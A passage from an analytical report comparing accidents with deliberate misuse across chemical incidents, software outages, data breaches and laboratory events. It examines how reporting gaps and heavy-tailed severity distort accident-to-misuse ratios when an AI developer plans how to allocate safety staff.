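| Castro-Delgado and colleagues | 1970–2021 | 353 | 44 | 0.1 |

The figure of 44 cannot be the number of people killed, because Castro-Delgado and colleagues also list the deadliest attack for each type of chemical, and those attacks killed 459 people in total. Three of them killed 200, 65 and 60 people.

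The 44 is probably the number of attacks that killed anyone. Castro-Delgado and colleagues give an average of 0.18 deaths for attacks with nerve agents and similar chemicals. There were about 47 of these attacks, and one killed 60 people, so the true average must be above one. But 0.18 would make sense as the share of attacks with at least one death, and the paper's text also reports it as a "mortality" of 18.18%. If this reading is right, about one chemical attack in eight was fatal. The reading doesn't explain the paper's total of 996 injuries, which is too large to be a number of attacks and too small to be a number of injuries, since the paper lists 5,500 injuries for a single attack.

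The gap between 921 and about 2,000 deaths seems to come mainly from one event. Santos and colleagues classify six of the attacks in their data (2.1%) as nerve gas attacks, averaging 224 deaths each, or about 1,346 in total. The best-known nerve gas attack by terrorists, Aum Shinrikyo's release of sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed only about a dozen people, so the data must include a far deadlier attack.

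The most likely candidate is the sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus in August 2013, during the Syrian civil war. American officials estimated that it killed 1,429 people, although some other counts were much lower. Santos and colleagues cite a Médecins Sans Frontières report of thousands of patients in Syria with symptoms of nerve poisoning. Western governments blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility. Tin and colleagues probably left this attack out, because they excluded ambiguous events and note that the database omits state terrorism. Castro-Delgado and colleagues also seem to have left it out, because the deadliest nerve gas attack they list killed 60 people.

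Without the six nerve gas attacks, Santos and colleagues' average falls from seven deaths to between two and three, close to Tin and colleagues' 2.7. *Modeling and Risk Analysis of Chemical Terrorist Attacks* repeats the average of seven as evidence of how dangerous these attacks are, without mentioning that a few attacks caused most of the deaths.

A smaller death toll can also depend on a questionable case. The deadliest event in Tin and colleagues' data killed 200 people in Uganda in March 2000, more than a fifth of all deaths in the data. *Chemical Warfare Agents in Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Pepper and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a cult-related mass murder, which many people would not call terrorism. In Iraq, insurgents carried out 15 chlorine attacks in 2006 and 2007 that killed 115 people, according to *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*. They used truck bombs, so the explosions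 rather than the chlorine may have caused many of the deaths.

The number of attacks is less sensitive to single events but still depends on the researchers' counting rules. In *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks*, DeLuca, Chai and colleagues (2020) found 383 attacks between 1970 and 2017 in the same database. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found 30 fewer over a longer period, after removing duplicate entries.

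A different database gives some support to the figure of 921 deaths. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* reports 965 deaths from 434 chemical events between 1990 and 2020. It covers fewer years and includes plots and threats, but it also excludes attacks by states. A reasonable estimate for chemical terrorism since 1970 is therefore 900 to 1,000 deaths, excluding attacks by states.

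### The ratio with and without Bhopal

A rough calculation shows how much the ratio of accidental to deliberate deaths depends on Bhopal and on which attacks are counted. American companies reported about 17 fatal accidents a year to the CSB between April 2020 and May 2026. At one death per accident, the same rate would give about 820 deaths over the 49 years from 1970 to 2018. The worldwide total is certainly higher, because this estimate covers only one country and leaves out disasters such as the 2015 warehouse explosions in Tianjin, China, which killed more than 160 people. The estimate is still useful as a minimum for ordinary accidents, and Bhopal adds another 5,295 deaths.

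Terrorists killed 921 people with chemicals over the same 49 years. States killed many more. In March 1988, Iraqi forces attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with mustard gas and nerve agents, killing up to 5,000 people. Adding Halabja and the American estimate for Damascus brings the number of deliberate deaths to as many as 7,350, not counting the Iranian soldiers Iraq killed with gas in the 1980s.

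| Deliberate deaths included | Bhopal as an accident | Without Bhopal | Bhopal as an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical terrorism only | 6.6 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.13 to 1 |
| Chemical terrorism, Halabja and Damascus | 0.8 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.06 to 1 |

Accidents killed 6.6 times as many people as chemical terrorism if Bhopal is included and about as many if it is not, although a full worldwide count of accidents would put them ahead even without Bhopal. The ratio also depends on which death toll is used for Bhopal. The state government's figure of 3,787 would lower the ratio to 5.0, while a figure of 20,000 would raise it to almost 23.

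If the count includes attacks by states, deliberate use of chemicals has killed more people than accidents have, even with Bhopal counted among the accidents. Starting the record in 1914 would make the gap much larger, because gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War.

The best available ratio of accidents to attacks on plants is 650 to one, from the French database, which counts events rather than deaths. An AI developer that divided 100 safety staff by this ratio would assign all 100 to accidents. If it instead used deaths from accidents and chemical terrorism, it would assign 87 to accidents, or 45 after adding deaths from the two state attacks.

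Which incidents to count depends on the decision. A chemical company deciding how many guards to hire should look at attacks on plants. A government deciding how tightly to control the ingredients of nerve gas should look at terrorists and hostile states, most of whom would use the chemicals far from where they were made. An AI developer faces both kinds of decision. Someone might break in to steal or sabotage a model, as an intruder might attack a plant. But most people who misuse AI do so as customers, outside the developer's premises, so chemical weapons are a closer comparison for this misuse than attacks on plants.

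## What do software outage and breach records show?

Records of software failures may be relevant to AI because AI developers are software companies, but the ratio of accidents to misuse is very different for outages and data breaches. Accidents cause most outages, in which a service stops working, while attackers cause most data breaches, in which private information reaches someone who should not have it.

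### Outages

Until recently, EU law required telecom companies to report serious disruptions to national regulators, who passed summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) analyses the 188 incidents from 2024. It measures severity in user hours, the number of users who lost service multiplied by the hours they went without it.

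| Cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User hours lost | Share of user hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 | 60% | 548 million | 31% |
| Human error | 35 | 19% | 402 million | 23% |
| Natural events | 25 | 13% | 605 million | 35% |
| Malicious action | 15 | 8% | 184 million | 11% |

System failures such as broken hardware, software bugs and faulty updates are unintentional, so they count as accidents along with human errors. That makes 148 accidents and 15 attacks, a ratio of 9.9 to one, close to the 10.8 to one in Manheim and Lewis's list of pathogen exposures. Measured by user hours, the ratio is only 5.2 to one. Counting floods and storms as accidents would raise the ratios to 11.5 to one by incidents and 8.5 to one by user hours.

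Arson, cut cables and cable theft, rather than hacking, accounted for practically all of the 184 million user hours lost to attacks in 2024. From 2012 to 2024, 48% of malicious incidents were denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a service with traffic until it fails. The 2024 figures alone would therefore be a poor guide for a company planning its defences against hackers.

The ratio also varies widely from year to year. Accidents caused 17 times as many lost user hours as attacks in 2023 but only five times as many in 2024, even though the ratio of accidents to attacks by number of incidents rose from 8.0 to 9.9. According to ENISA, human error alone caused 90% of the user hours lost in 2021.

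In October 2024 a broader law, the NIS2 Directive, replaced the telecom rule. ENISA's online database, which also covers sectors such as energy, banking and health, listed 1,954 incidents for 2025 as of June 2026. National authorities attributed 941 of them to malicious actions, 447 to system failures and 313 to human error. They did not know the cause of another 473, and some incidents have more than one cause. There were about 0.8 accidents for each attack, but attacks caused only 9% of the user hours lost, and accidents caused almost nine times as many.

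In the same database, the 2024 ratio of accidents to attacks is 2.0 by number of incidents and 1.3 by user hours. Within a year, one ratio fell by more than half and the other rose almost sevenfold. Some of this change probably comes from the new law, which changed who reports and what they report. The two measures can also diverge because an intrusion that interrupts no service adds an incident but no user hours.

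### Data breaches

Australian businesses and federal agencies must tell the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) about any breach likely to cause serious harm. OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* (2026) reports 1,205 notifications for the year, of which 716 (59%) involved malicious or criminal activity. Privacy commissioner Carly Kind's *Latest Notifiable Data Breach statistics for January to June 2025* attributes 193 breaches in the first half of the year to human error, and IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs* (2026) gives 194 for the second half. Human error therefore caused 387 reported breaches in 2025, about half as many as malicious or criminal activity.

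Kind describes a typical accident in which a developer hired by a government agency to work on its website ran a script without permission. The script made private documents public, and search engines indexed them.

Public bodies in the state of New South Wales report to a different regulator, and their breaches involve accidents more often than attacks. Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *MNDB Scheme Data Snapshot* (2026) covers 87 notifications from July to December 2025. Human error played a part in 87% of them and malicious attacks in 24%, with some breaches having both causes. That is 3.6 accidents per attack, compared with 0.5 in the national figures for the same months. The difference may arise because criminals prefer businesses that can pay a ransom, or because public bodies send out more letters and files that can go astray.

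Attacks outnumber accidents by the widest margin in the American figures. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025) lists 1,732 compromises of personal data in the first half of the year. They include 1,348 cyberattacks, 34 physical attacks and 129 system and human errors, or almost 11 attacks for every accident.

Accidents may matter more when we count people affected instead of compromises. Cyberattacks made up 78% of compromises but led to 69% of the notices sent to victims, or 115 million of 166 million (Insurance Journal, 2025). The other compromises averaged about 133,000 notices each, compared with 85,000 for each cyberattack. Even if all the other notices came from accidents, cyberattacks would still have affected more than twice as many people as accidents did.

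The number of victims also changes much faster than the number of breaches. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Data Breaches Hit Record High but Victim Numbers Decline* reports that American victims fell from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 279 million in 2025, while compromises rose by 5%. Victim numbers fell mainly because nothing in 2025 matched the huge breaches that hit customers of the cloud company Snowflake. They then rebounded. Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) counts more than 471 million notices in the first half of 2026.

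The largest collection is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. It covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, mostly from late 2024 to late 2025. Employees' errors, such as sending data to the wrong person or leaving a database open to the internet, caused 1,750 of them.

| Record | Period | Accidents per attack |
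|---|---|---|
| EU telecom outages | 2024 | 9.9 |
| New South Wales public bodies, breaches | July–December 2025 | 3.6 |
| Australia, breaches | 2025 | 0.5 |
| United States, breaches | January–June 2025 | 0.09 |
| Verizon's worldwide breaches | 2024–25 | 0.09 |

An AI developer that allocated 100 safety staff in proportion to the telecom record would assign 91 to accidents, compared with 8 if it used Verizon's record.

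Verizon's figure depends partly on how it separates accidents from misuse. It classifies 766 breaches as "privilege misuse", in which insiders abuse their access. In 60% of these the motive was convenience, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Breaking a rule without meaning harm is an accident under the definition used here. Counting those cases as accidents would lower the ratio from about 12 attacks per accident to about nine.

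The share of breaches caused by errors has fallen steeply, from 25% in the 2024 edition to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. But the number of errors in the data rose from roughly 1,460 in the 2025 edition (12% of about 12,200 breaches) to 1,750 in the 2026 edition, so the falling share doesn't show that companies have become more careful. Verizon explains that it had recruited new contributors and begun collecting data in bulk on extortion and espionage campaigns, which would add attacks but few errors. The share also varies by region. Computer Weekly reports that errors caused 14% of the breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, down from 19%.

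### CrowdStrike and NotPetya

Two of the costliest software failures on record, one an accident and the other an attack, began with an update to software that companies trusted.

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that detects intrusions on its customers' computers. The update was in one of the small files that CrowdStrike uses to deliver new detection rules separately from updates to the program itself. The file made Falcon look for a 21st input when the program had supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory outside the input data. Because Falcon runs in the core of the Windows operating system, the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again whenever they restarted. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the file through, and the company had released it to all customers at once instead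 of trying it on a small group first.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the world's total. The failures disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. No data leaked, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one by one.

NotPetya spread on 27 June 2017. The attackers, whom American prosecutors later identified as Russian military intelligence officers, had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, tax software used by many Ukrainian businesses, and hidden malicious code in M.E.Doc's updates. Unlike the CrowdStrike file, NotPetya could copy itself from one computer to the next, through a flaw in Windows and by reusing passwords it found on infected machines. It scrambled the contents of disks and displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could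 not get their files back.

The attack hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and power companies, then spread through the internal networks of multinationals with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and FedEx's European subsidiary. It also hit Rosneft, a Russian state oil company, which suggests that the attackers did not plan all of the damage. An analyst who counts only intended harm as misuse would have to count part of the loss as accidental, as in the case of the alleged saboteur at Bhopal.

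The usual estimate of NotPetya's cost is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that a former official, Tom Bossert, confirmed to *Wired*, and the government has not published its calculation. Six large companies reported losses totaling about $2.3 billion, including $870 million at Merck and up to $300 million at Maersk. The rest of the $10 billion would have to come from other victims or from costs that these companies did not report. Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, so the early company figures may be too low.

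The most widely quoted estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage is $5.4 billion, from the insurance firm Parametrix. Parametrix modelled only the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, and concluded that the outage disrupted about a quarter of them, at an average cost of $44 million each.

Dividing $5.4 billion by $10 billion gives an accident-to-misuse ratio of 0.54, but using the $2.3 billion in reported losses for NotPetya instead gives 2.4. The estimates are therefore too rough to show which event cost more.

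Losses at two transport companies suggest that the cause mattered less than how much each company depended on its computers. Maersk had to rebuild about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers after the NotPetya attack. Delta Air Lines had to reset about 40,000 servers by hand after the faulty CrowdStrike update and cancelled about 7,000 flights. It put its loss at $500 million in lost revenue and extra costs such as compensation and hotel rooms.

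Neither event would count as a breach in Verizon's data, because neither disclosed private information to outsiders. Breach records can therefore omit some of the worst attacks and accidents.

### Attackers who adapt

Attacking software is much easier than attacking with germs or nerve gas. Aum Shinrikyo failed with anthrax despite having plenty of money. A hacker can work from another country without handling anything dangerous, and can use the same code against thousands of organisations. A failed attempt usually does the hacker little harm, so they can try again the next day. Verizon found that organisations facing bursts of denial-of-service attacks typically experienced about 17 in a year.

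Cybercrime can also be profitable. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, featured in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data. About 69% of victims refused to pay, but the median payment from the rest was nearly $140,000. American victims reported losing more than $16 billion to internet crime in 2024, up 33% in a year (HSToday, *FBI Releases Annual Internet Crime Report*, 2025). Few people have made money from releasing a pathogen, so biological attacks offer no comparable financial incentive.

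Attackers also respond to defenders. Closing one route into a network can send attackers to another, whereas repairing one valve in a chemical plant does not make the others more likely to leak. In Verizon's data, the share of attacks that began with an exploited software flaw rose from 20% to 31% between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The share that began with stolen passwords fell from 22% to 13%, or to 16% under the earlier counting method.

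Defenders also fell behind. They fully fixed 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation had about 50% more of these flaws to fix, so the delay reflects a heavier load as well as slow work.

A base rate for attacks on software can therefore go out of date quickly. Manheim and Lewis could reasonably combine four decades of laboratory events, but the mix of causes behind data breaches can change from one half-year to the next. OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* attributes 69% of Australian breaches to malicious or criminal attacks. In the next half-year, that share was 59%, while the share caused by human error had risen from 29% to 37%. As with thefts from American laboratories, a low rate may also reflect strong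 defences, and a company that cuts them gives attackers a reason to return.

### When an accident makes an attack possible

NotPetya exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft programmers had introduced by mistake years earlier. The US National Security Agency had discovered the flaw and built a tool to exploit it, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many companies had not installed it by June, when the attack began. The harm was deliberate, but it depended on an accidental flaw, and slow maintenance made it worse.

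About 31% of the roughly 20,000 attacks in Verizon's analysis of entry routes, or about 6,200, began with an exploited flaw. Counting these as accidents as well as attacks, along with the 1,750 errors, would give one accident for every 2.5 attacks instead of one for every 12. The AI developer would then assign 28 of its 100 safety staff to accidents, up from eight.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* reports that 60% of intrusions in the EU between July 2024 and June 2025 began with phishing, in which attackers trick people with deceptive messages, while only 21% began with an exploited software flaw. But a person who falls for a trick has usually made a mistake. Verizon found that unintentional human actions contributed to 62% of all breaches, so most attacks depend on an accidental weakness if that term includes human mistakes as well as software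 flaws.

Work against one kind of harm can therefore reduce the other. Removing bugs, for example, prevents crashes and closes routes for attackers. But work against one kind can also increase the other. Companies bought Falcon to stop attackers, so a budget would list it under misuse prevention, yet it caused one of the largest accidents in computing history. Fast, automatic updates would have protected many companies from NotPetya, but they are also why the CrowdStrike file reached so many machines within 78 minutes.

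### AI-assisted attacks

Attackers now use AI widely, but evidence from 2025 and early 2026 does not show that this has changed the ratio of accidents to attacks much. Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 malicious users Anthropic had taken action against between March 2025 and February 2026. Most wanted help with already well-known methods, and fewer than 2.5% of the observed uses involved rare techniques.

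Phishing was the most common AI-assisted way of getting into a network, yet its share of breaches stayed at 16%. The share involving exploited flaws rose, but CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that the researchers blame slow patching more than AI. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) puts more weight on AI, which it says has cut the time attacks take from months to hours. Faster attacks could lead to more of them, but the release doesn't estimate how many.

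IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* found a 56% increase in AI-driven attacks. How much that changes the overall ratio depends on how common such attacks were to begin with. IBM also sells security products, so it has a financial interest in how serious the threat appears. Verizon's breach data end in November 2025, so they miss attacks that used the stronger models of 2026, and Verizon warns that its assessment could soon be out of date.

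AI is also adding to accidental data exposure. In Verizon's data, 45% of employees regularly used AI services on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, many through personal accounts. Sending company data to unapproved AI services became the third most common type of non-malicious insider action that monitoring software detected, and its share quadrupled in a year. Employees most often sent source code, which could help an attacker find flaws if it leaked.

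## How far do reporting gaps distort the ratios?

All the ratios so far compare recorded events, and no record is complete. The gaps make a ratio misleading only when one kind of event is more likely to be recorded than the other. If laboratories hid half their accidents and attackers hid half their attacks, the ratio between the two would stay the same.

### Correcting a ratio for missing events

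The *reporting rate* is the share of real events that end up in a record. The number of recorded accidents equals the true number multiplied by the reporting rate for accidents, and the same holds for misuse. Dividing the first by the second gives:

observed ratio = true ratio × (accident reporting rate ÷ misuse reporting rate)

Manheim and Lewis's list of pathogen exposures, with 65 accidents and six deliberate events, shows how much correcting for reporting gaps can change the ratio. The reporting rates in this table are invented.

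| Accidents that become known | Deliberate events that become known | True accidents | True deliberate events | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1,300 | 10 | 130 to 1 |
| 30% | 30% | 217 | 20 | 10.8 to 1 |
| 50% | 5% | 130 | 120 | 1.1 to 1 |

The first row would fit a world where laboratories rarely report needle pricks but most attacks make the news. The last row would fit a world where laboratories report fairly diligently but governments hide their weapons tests. The list is the same in both worlds, but an AI developer dividing 100 safety staff by the true ratio would assign 99 to accidents in the first and 52 in the last.

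Deliberate events would outnumber accidents only if accidents were more than 10.8 times as likely to become known. The larger the observed ratio, the larger the difference in reporting needed to reverse it. The ratio in the French industrial database, about 650 events for every attack, is therefore much harder to reverse than the ratio in the Australian breach figures, about two attacks for every accident.

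Underreporting leaves the ratio between two kinds of incident unchanged only if both are underreported at the same rate. Klotz (2019), in *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”*, examined 128 incidents that American high-containment laboratories reported to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and attributed 86 of them (67%) to human error. Klotz thought missing reports were unlikely to change that percentage, because they would reduce the human errors and the total by the same factor. But if people reported their own mistakes half as often as equipment failures, the true share would be 80%. Equal reporting is even less likely for accidents and misuse, since the people involved have different reasons for secrecy.

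### Why accidents go unrecorded

An event has to pass several filters to reach a public database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six for AI. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. Losses compound across the filters, so if each one let through 60% of events (another invented figure), fewer than 5% would reach the database.

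Laboratory accidents go unreported for similar reasons. *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (Ross and Harper, 2023), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, reports that most countries do not require laboratories to document or report accidental breaches. Laboratories that do log an accident often don't tell the national authorities. Some managers create a culture of fear in which workers stay silent, and governments don't want their countries listed as outbreak "hotspots". Manheim and Lewis add that workers may expect blame even when they took every precaution, and that their laboratories could lose funding.

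The press mainly reveals accidents that involve a death or a scandal. In 2004 three researchers at Boston University caught tularemia, a dangerous bacterial disease. The university broke the law by delaying its report, and the delay made the news. Manheim and Lewis doubt that anyone would have paid attention otherwise. Because deaths get noticed more than mild infections, a count of accidental deaths probably needs less correction than a count of accidents.

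The most direct evidence of undercounting comes from an anonymous survey of Belgian laboratories covering 2007 to 2012. According to Manheim and Lewis, only three laboratory infections in Belgium had become public, and the survey uncovered another 74 to 95. So about 3% to 4% of the known infections were public, and the true share is lower if people who didn't answer had infections to report. At least 19 of the newly found infections, but none of the three public ones, involved more dangerous germs, such as those that cause tuberculosis and rabies.

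If that rate applied to Manheim and Lewis's 65 accidents, and they had missed no deliberate events, the true ratio would be between 280 and 350 to one. Their list probably includes a larger share of accidents than the Belgian public record does, because it also draws on official documents.

Manheim and Lewis also compared their list with a 2019 review of medical papers, which contained only three of their 71 events. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the review covered infections in American workplaces from 2006 to 2015, and only about 17 of the 71 events were human infections in American laboratories during those years. If the three events were among those 17, the review still missed more than 80% of them.

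Official records have gaps too. The Sunshine Project requested records from universities. Although they met only a fraction of its requests, it found many events that are missing from the Federal Select Agent Program's reports for the same years. Some of those events may have fallen outside the program's rules, but the official reports also omit several American accidents that other sources had already made public.

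The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar gap when it studied cases in which laboratories wrongly believed they had killed a germ. The program knew of 10 such incidents between 2003 and 2015, and the GAO found 11 more. The program had not asked laboratories to identify such incidents on its forms.

How researchers look for accidents also affects how many they find. Ross and Harper note that earlier studies found nearly 4,000 laboratory infections worldwide up to 1976, compared with the 309 that Blacksell and colleagues found for 2000 to 2021. Laboratories may have become safer, but key earlier studies also surveyed staff directly, while the recent one relied on published reports. The researchers concluded that the figures could not show a trend.

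### Why misuse goes unrecorded

Governments have strong reasons to hide biological attacks, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans even the development of such weapons. Manheim and Lewis are nearly certain that some events involving biological weapons will never become known. Governments also keep accidents in their weapons programmes secret. The three deaths in the American programme became public only under pressure from Congress towards the end of the Vietnam War. The hundreds of infections there became known much later, when researchers reviewed medical records that are still closed to the public.

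Failed plots are also easy to miss. Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological attacks and attempts to obtain Ebola virus stayed secret until after its chemical attack. Even a successful attack may go unrecognised if it looks like a natural outbreak, as the anthrax epidemic in Rhodesia did to some researchers.

Attacks by terrorists who want publicity are much easier to count than secret tests on prisoners. The American anthrax letters of 2001, for example, would have been hard to overlook. The misuse reporting rate is therefore an average of very different rates, perhaps close to 100% for open terrorism and close to zero for secret tests. Applying one rate to all six deliberate events in Manheim and Lewis's list, as the table above does, hides this difference.

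Crime victims also often don't report what happened. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that only about 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private organisation that handles consumer complaints). At that rate, the roughly 62,000 complaints the FBI received in 2025 about one kind of cryptocurrency investment fraud would imply more than 1.2 million victims. The surveys predate today's AI-assisted scams, so the current rate may differ.

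The invented 5% rates in the table are realistic for some kinds of accident and some kinds of misuse. It is much harder to find evidence on whether both rates, or only one, are low within a single field. If the Belgian rate held for laboratory accidents, deliberate events would outnumber accidents only if people knew of fewer than about one in 300 deliberate events. Such a low rate is implausible for terrorism, but nobody can rule it out for secret state programmes.

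A record without any misuse cannot be corrected in the same way, because zero divided by any reporting rate is still zero. The earlier minimum of about 200 select agent releases for every theft came from a record with no thefts, and it depends on laboratories noticing every theft. If they noticed only one in ten, the minimum would fall to about 20. A laboratory that finds material missing but doesn't suspect theft would report a loss instead.

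### How definitions add and remove events

A publicly known event can be missing from a record because it falls outside the record's definition. The Federal Select Agent Program's 2024 report says that since 2003 there have been "no deaths among laboratory workers" from work with listed germs and toxins in regulated laboratories. That count leaves out a University of Chicago researcher who died of plague in 2009.

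CDC's *Fatal Laboratory-Acquired Infection with an Attenuated Yersinia pestis Strain* explains that the researcher had been working with a weakened strain of the plague bacterium that the program had excluded from its list. The strain was bad at absorbing iron, and even very large doses killed fewer than 3% of mice in later tests. But the researcher had an undiagnosed genetic condition that overloads the body with iron, which may have made up for the strain's weakness. Another laboratory in the same building worked with a fully virulent strain that was on the list. If that strain had caused the death, the program could not have made its claim.

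Manheim and Lewis count the Chicago death because they include any germ that could be used as a weapon. The death therefore appears in one record but not the other, even though nobody concealed it. The program also revises its list periodically, most recently in January 2025, so its count of releases can change even if laboratory safety does not.

The word "release" can also mislead. Klotz quotes a Boston University web page saying that none of North America's six existing laboratories at the highest safety level had ever had "a release or community incident". Federal auditors had found four cases in which live Ebola or Marburg virus left such laboratories for less secure ones. Klotz calls the university's statement misleading but technically correct, since none of the viruses reached the public.

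Rules for reporting spills differ even between American agencies. The NIH requires laboratories to report every spill of a germ that contains engineered DNA. The select agent rules exempt a spill inside a safety cabinet or one where the worker wore suitable protection with its own filtered air supply. The same spill can therefore count as an accident in one federal record and not in the other.

Analysts must also decide where one event ends and the next begins. Over 12 years, an American military laboratory sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories, believing the samples were dead. An analyst could record that as one mistaken procedure or as hundreds of dangerous shipments. Manheim and Lewis took the first approach when they recorded the mistaken mailing of pandemic influenza samples as a single entry.

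Rule-breaking can count as either accident or misuse, depending on how the source classifies it. Canada's laboratory system files deliberate corner-cutting under "human factors", while Verizon files employees' shortcuts under "privilege misuse". An analyst who copied these labels would count the Canadian cases as accidents and the Verizon cases as misuse.

Legal definitions can also hide deliberate acts. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Voluntary Incident Reporting* covers 213 incidents that laboratories had no legal duty to report, for example because they were exempt from licensing. These include 139 reports of contact with a germ or toxin and three stolen biological agents. The agency doesn't give the thieves' motives, and the thieves may have been more interested in the container than the agent inside. Still, an analyst who looked only at mandatory reports would miss these thefts.

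### Separating exposure from danger

Even a complete record would not show how dangerous a technology is without a measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts of AI incidents mix together how likely people are to notice and report harm, how widely people use AI, and how much harm each use causes. A rise in recorded incidents could therefore come from more press attention, more users or more dangerous systems.

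The method begins with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count and over what period. One of its examples is how many crashes involving injury or property damage self-driving vehicles have per million miles on American public roads in a year.

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods. Direct measurements, such as mandatory crash reports, are the strongest evidence. Without them, the analyst combines partial sources, such as surveys and company statistics. If those are also lacking, experts estimate a plausible range. The analyst should abstain if the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom or if the experts can't agree.

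Comparing the two periods leads to one of four labels:

| | Exposure growing | Exposure shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Companies reported 537 self-driving crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million over the same period. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but crashes per mile fell by about 42%, so the label is "mitigating".

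Mengesha and colleagues give each estimate a margin of error, repeatedly draw random values within those margins and count how often each label comes up. They then adjust for doubt about the direction of each trend, which leaves "mitigating" at 91%, "escalating" at 2% and 7% unclassifiable. These percentages depend on the margins of error, which they chose by judgment.

They gave no estimate for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition software. Campaigners had documented only a few cases a year, and the other available figure was about 60,000 searches by federal agencies over several years. The true number of wrongful arrests could be almost anywhere between the two.

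Analysts can use the same rule to decide whether to give an accident-to-misuse ratio. The true ratios in the first and last rows of the table of invented reporting rates differ by a factor of 120, so an analyst who finds both rows plausible should not give a ratio.

### Why trends are more reliable than levels

Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals because a constant reporting rate cancels out of a trend. Suppose a database captures one incident in ten every year, and its count rises from 50 one year to 75 the next. The true number has risen from 500 to 750, so both have grown by half. An analyst who didn't know the reporting rate could still calculate the growth, but not the true total.

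This also works for the ratio of accidents to misuse. If the recorded ratio falls from ten to five while both reporting rates hold steady, the true ratio has also halved, whatever it was at the start. An AI developer could reasonably move some staff from accidents to misuse in response, but could not use the change to work out how many staff each problem needs.

But reporting rates often change. USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress on Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents* (2007) counts 83 reports from February 2003 to the end of 2006. The select agent program received 282 in 2024 alone. Manheim and Lewis think that actual accidents have stayed fairly steady or fallen, and that laboratories have become better at reporting minor ones. An analyst who assumed a constant reporting rate would conclude that laboratories had become about 13 times as accident-prone. The EU's new reporting law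 creates a similar problem for the European outage figures.

Misuse rates are especially hard to estimate. The opportunity for harm from self-driving cars grows with the distance driven, which companies can measure, but for attacks it depends on how many people try, and attackers don't publish their failures. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-assisted attacks on large financial companies, partly because they had no count of attempts. The data on successful attacks were also erratic, with recorded breaches at these companies falling from 117 to 50 in a year while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall probably reflects noise and changes in which organisations shared data with Verizon.

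## Do event counts matter when a few events do most of the harm?

Even a complete count of accidents and attacks would ignore how much harm each one did. A planner who wants to prevent harm needs to know the *expected harm*, which is the number of events expected in a year multiplied by their mean severity. Suppose laboratories average 100 accidents a year, with a mean of 0.01 deaths each, and one attack a year, with a mean of two deaths. Attacks would then kill an average of two people a year and accidents one, even though accidents are 100 times as common.

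Mean severity is easy to estimate when events are similar in size, but hard when a few are enormous. Adding the world's tallest person to a group of 100 adults barely changes their average height, but adding a billionaire can raise their average wealth a hundredfold. Severity has a *heavy tail* when, as with wealth, a few very large cases account for much of the total. Deaths from chemical accidents have a heavy tail, since Bhopal alone killed more people than decades of ordinary American accidents.

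Statisticians often describe a heavy tail with a *power law*. In the simplest version, the chance that an event exceeds size s is s^−a, so making the size ten times larger always cuts the chance by the same factor. That factor is 10 if a is 1 and about 32 if a is 1.5, so a smaller a means a heavier tail. When a is 1 or less, the mean severity is infinite, and the average of the recorded events tends to keep rising as the record gets longer.

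### An invented example

Suppose accidents happen ten times a year and attacks once a year, and every event kills at least one person. Suppose also that the chance of killing more than s people is s^−1.5 for an accident and s^−1 for an attack. Multiplying each chance by the number of events per year gives the yearly rate of accidents or attacks that kill more than s people.

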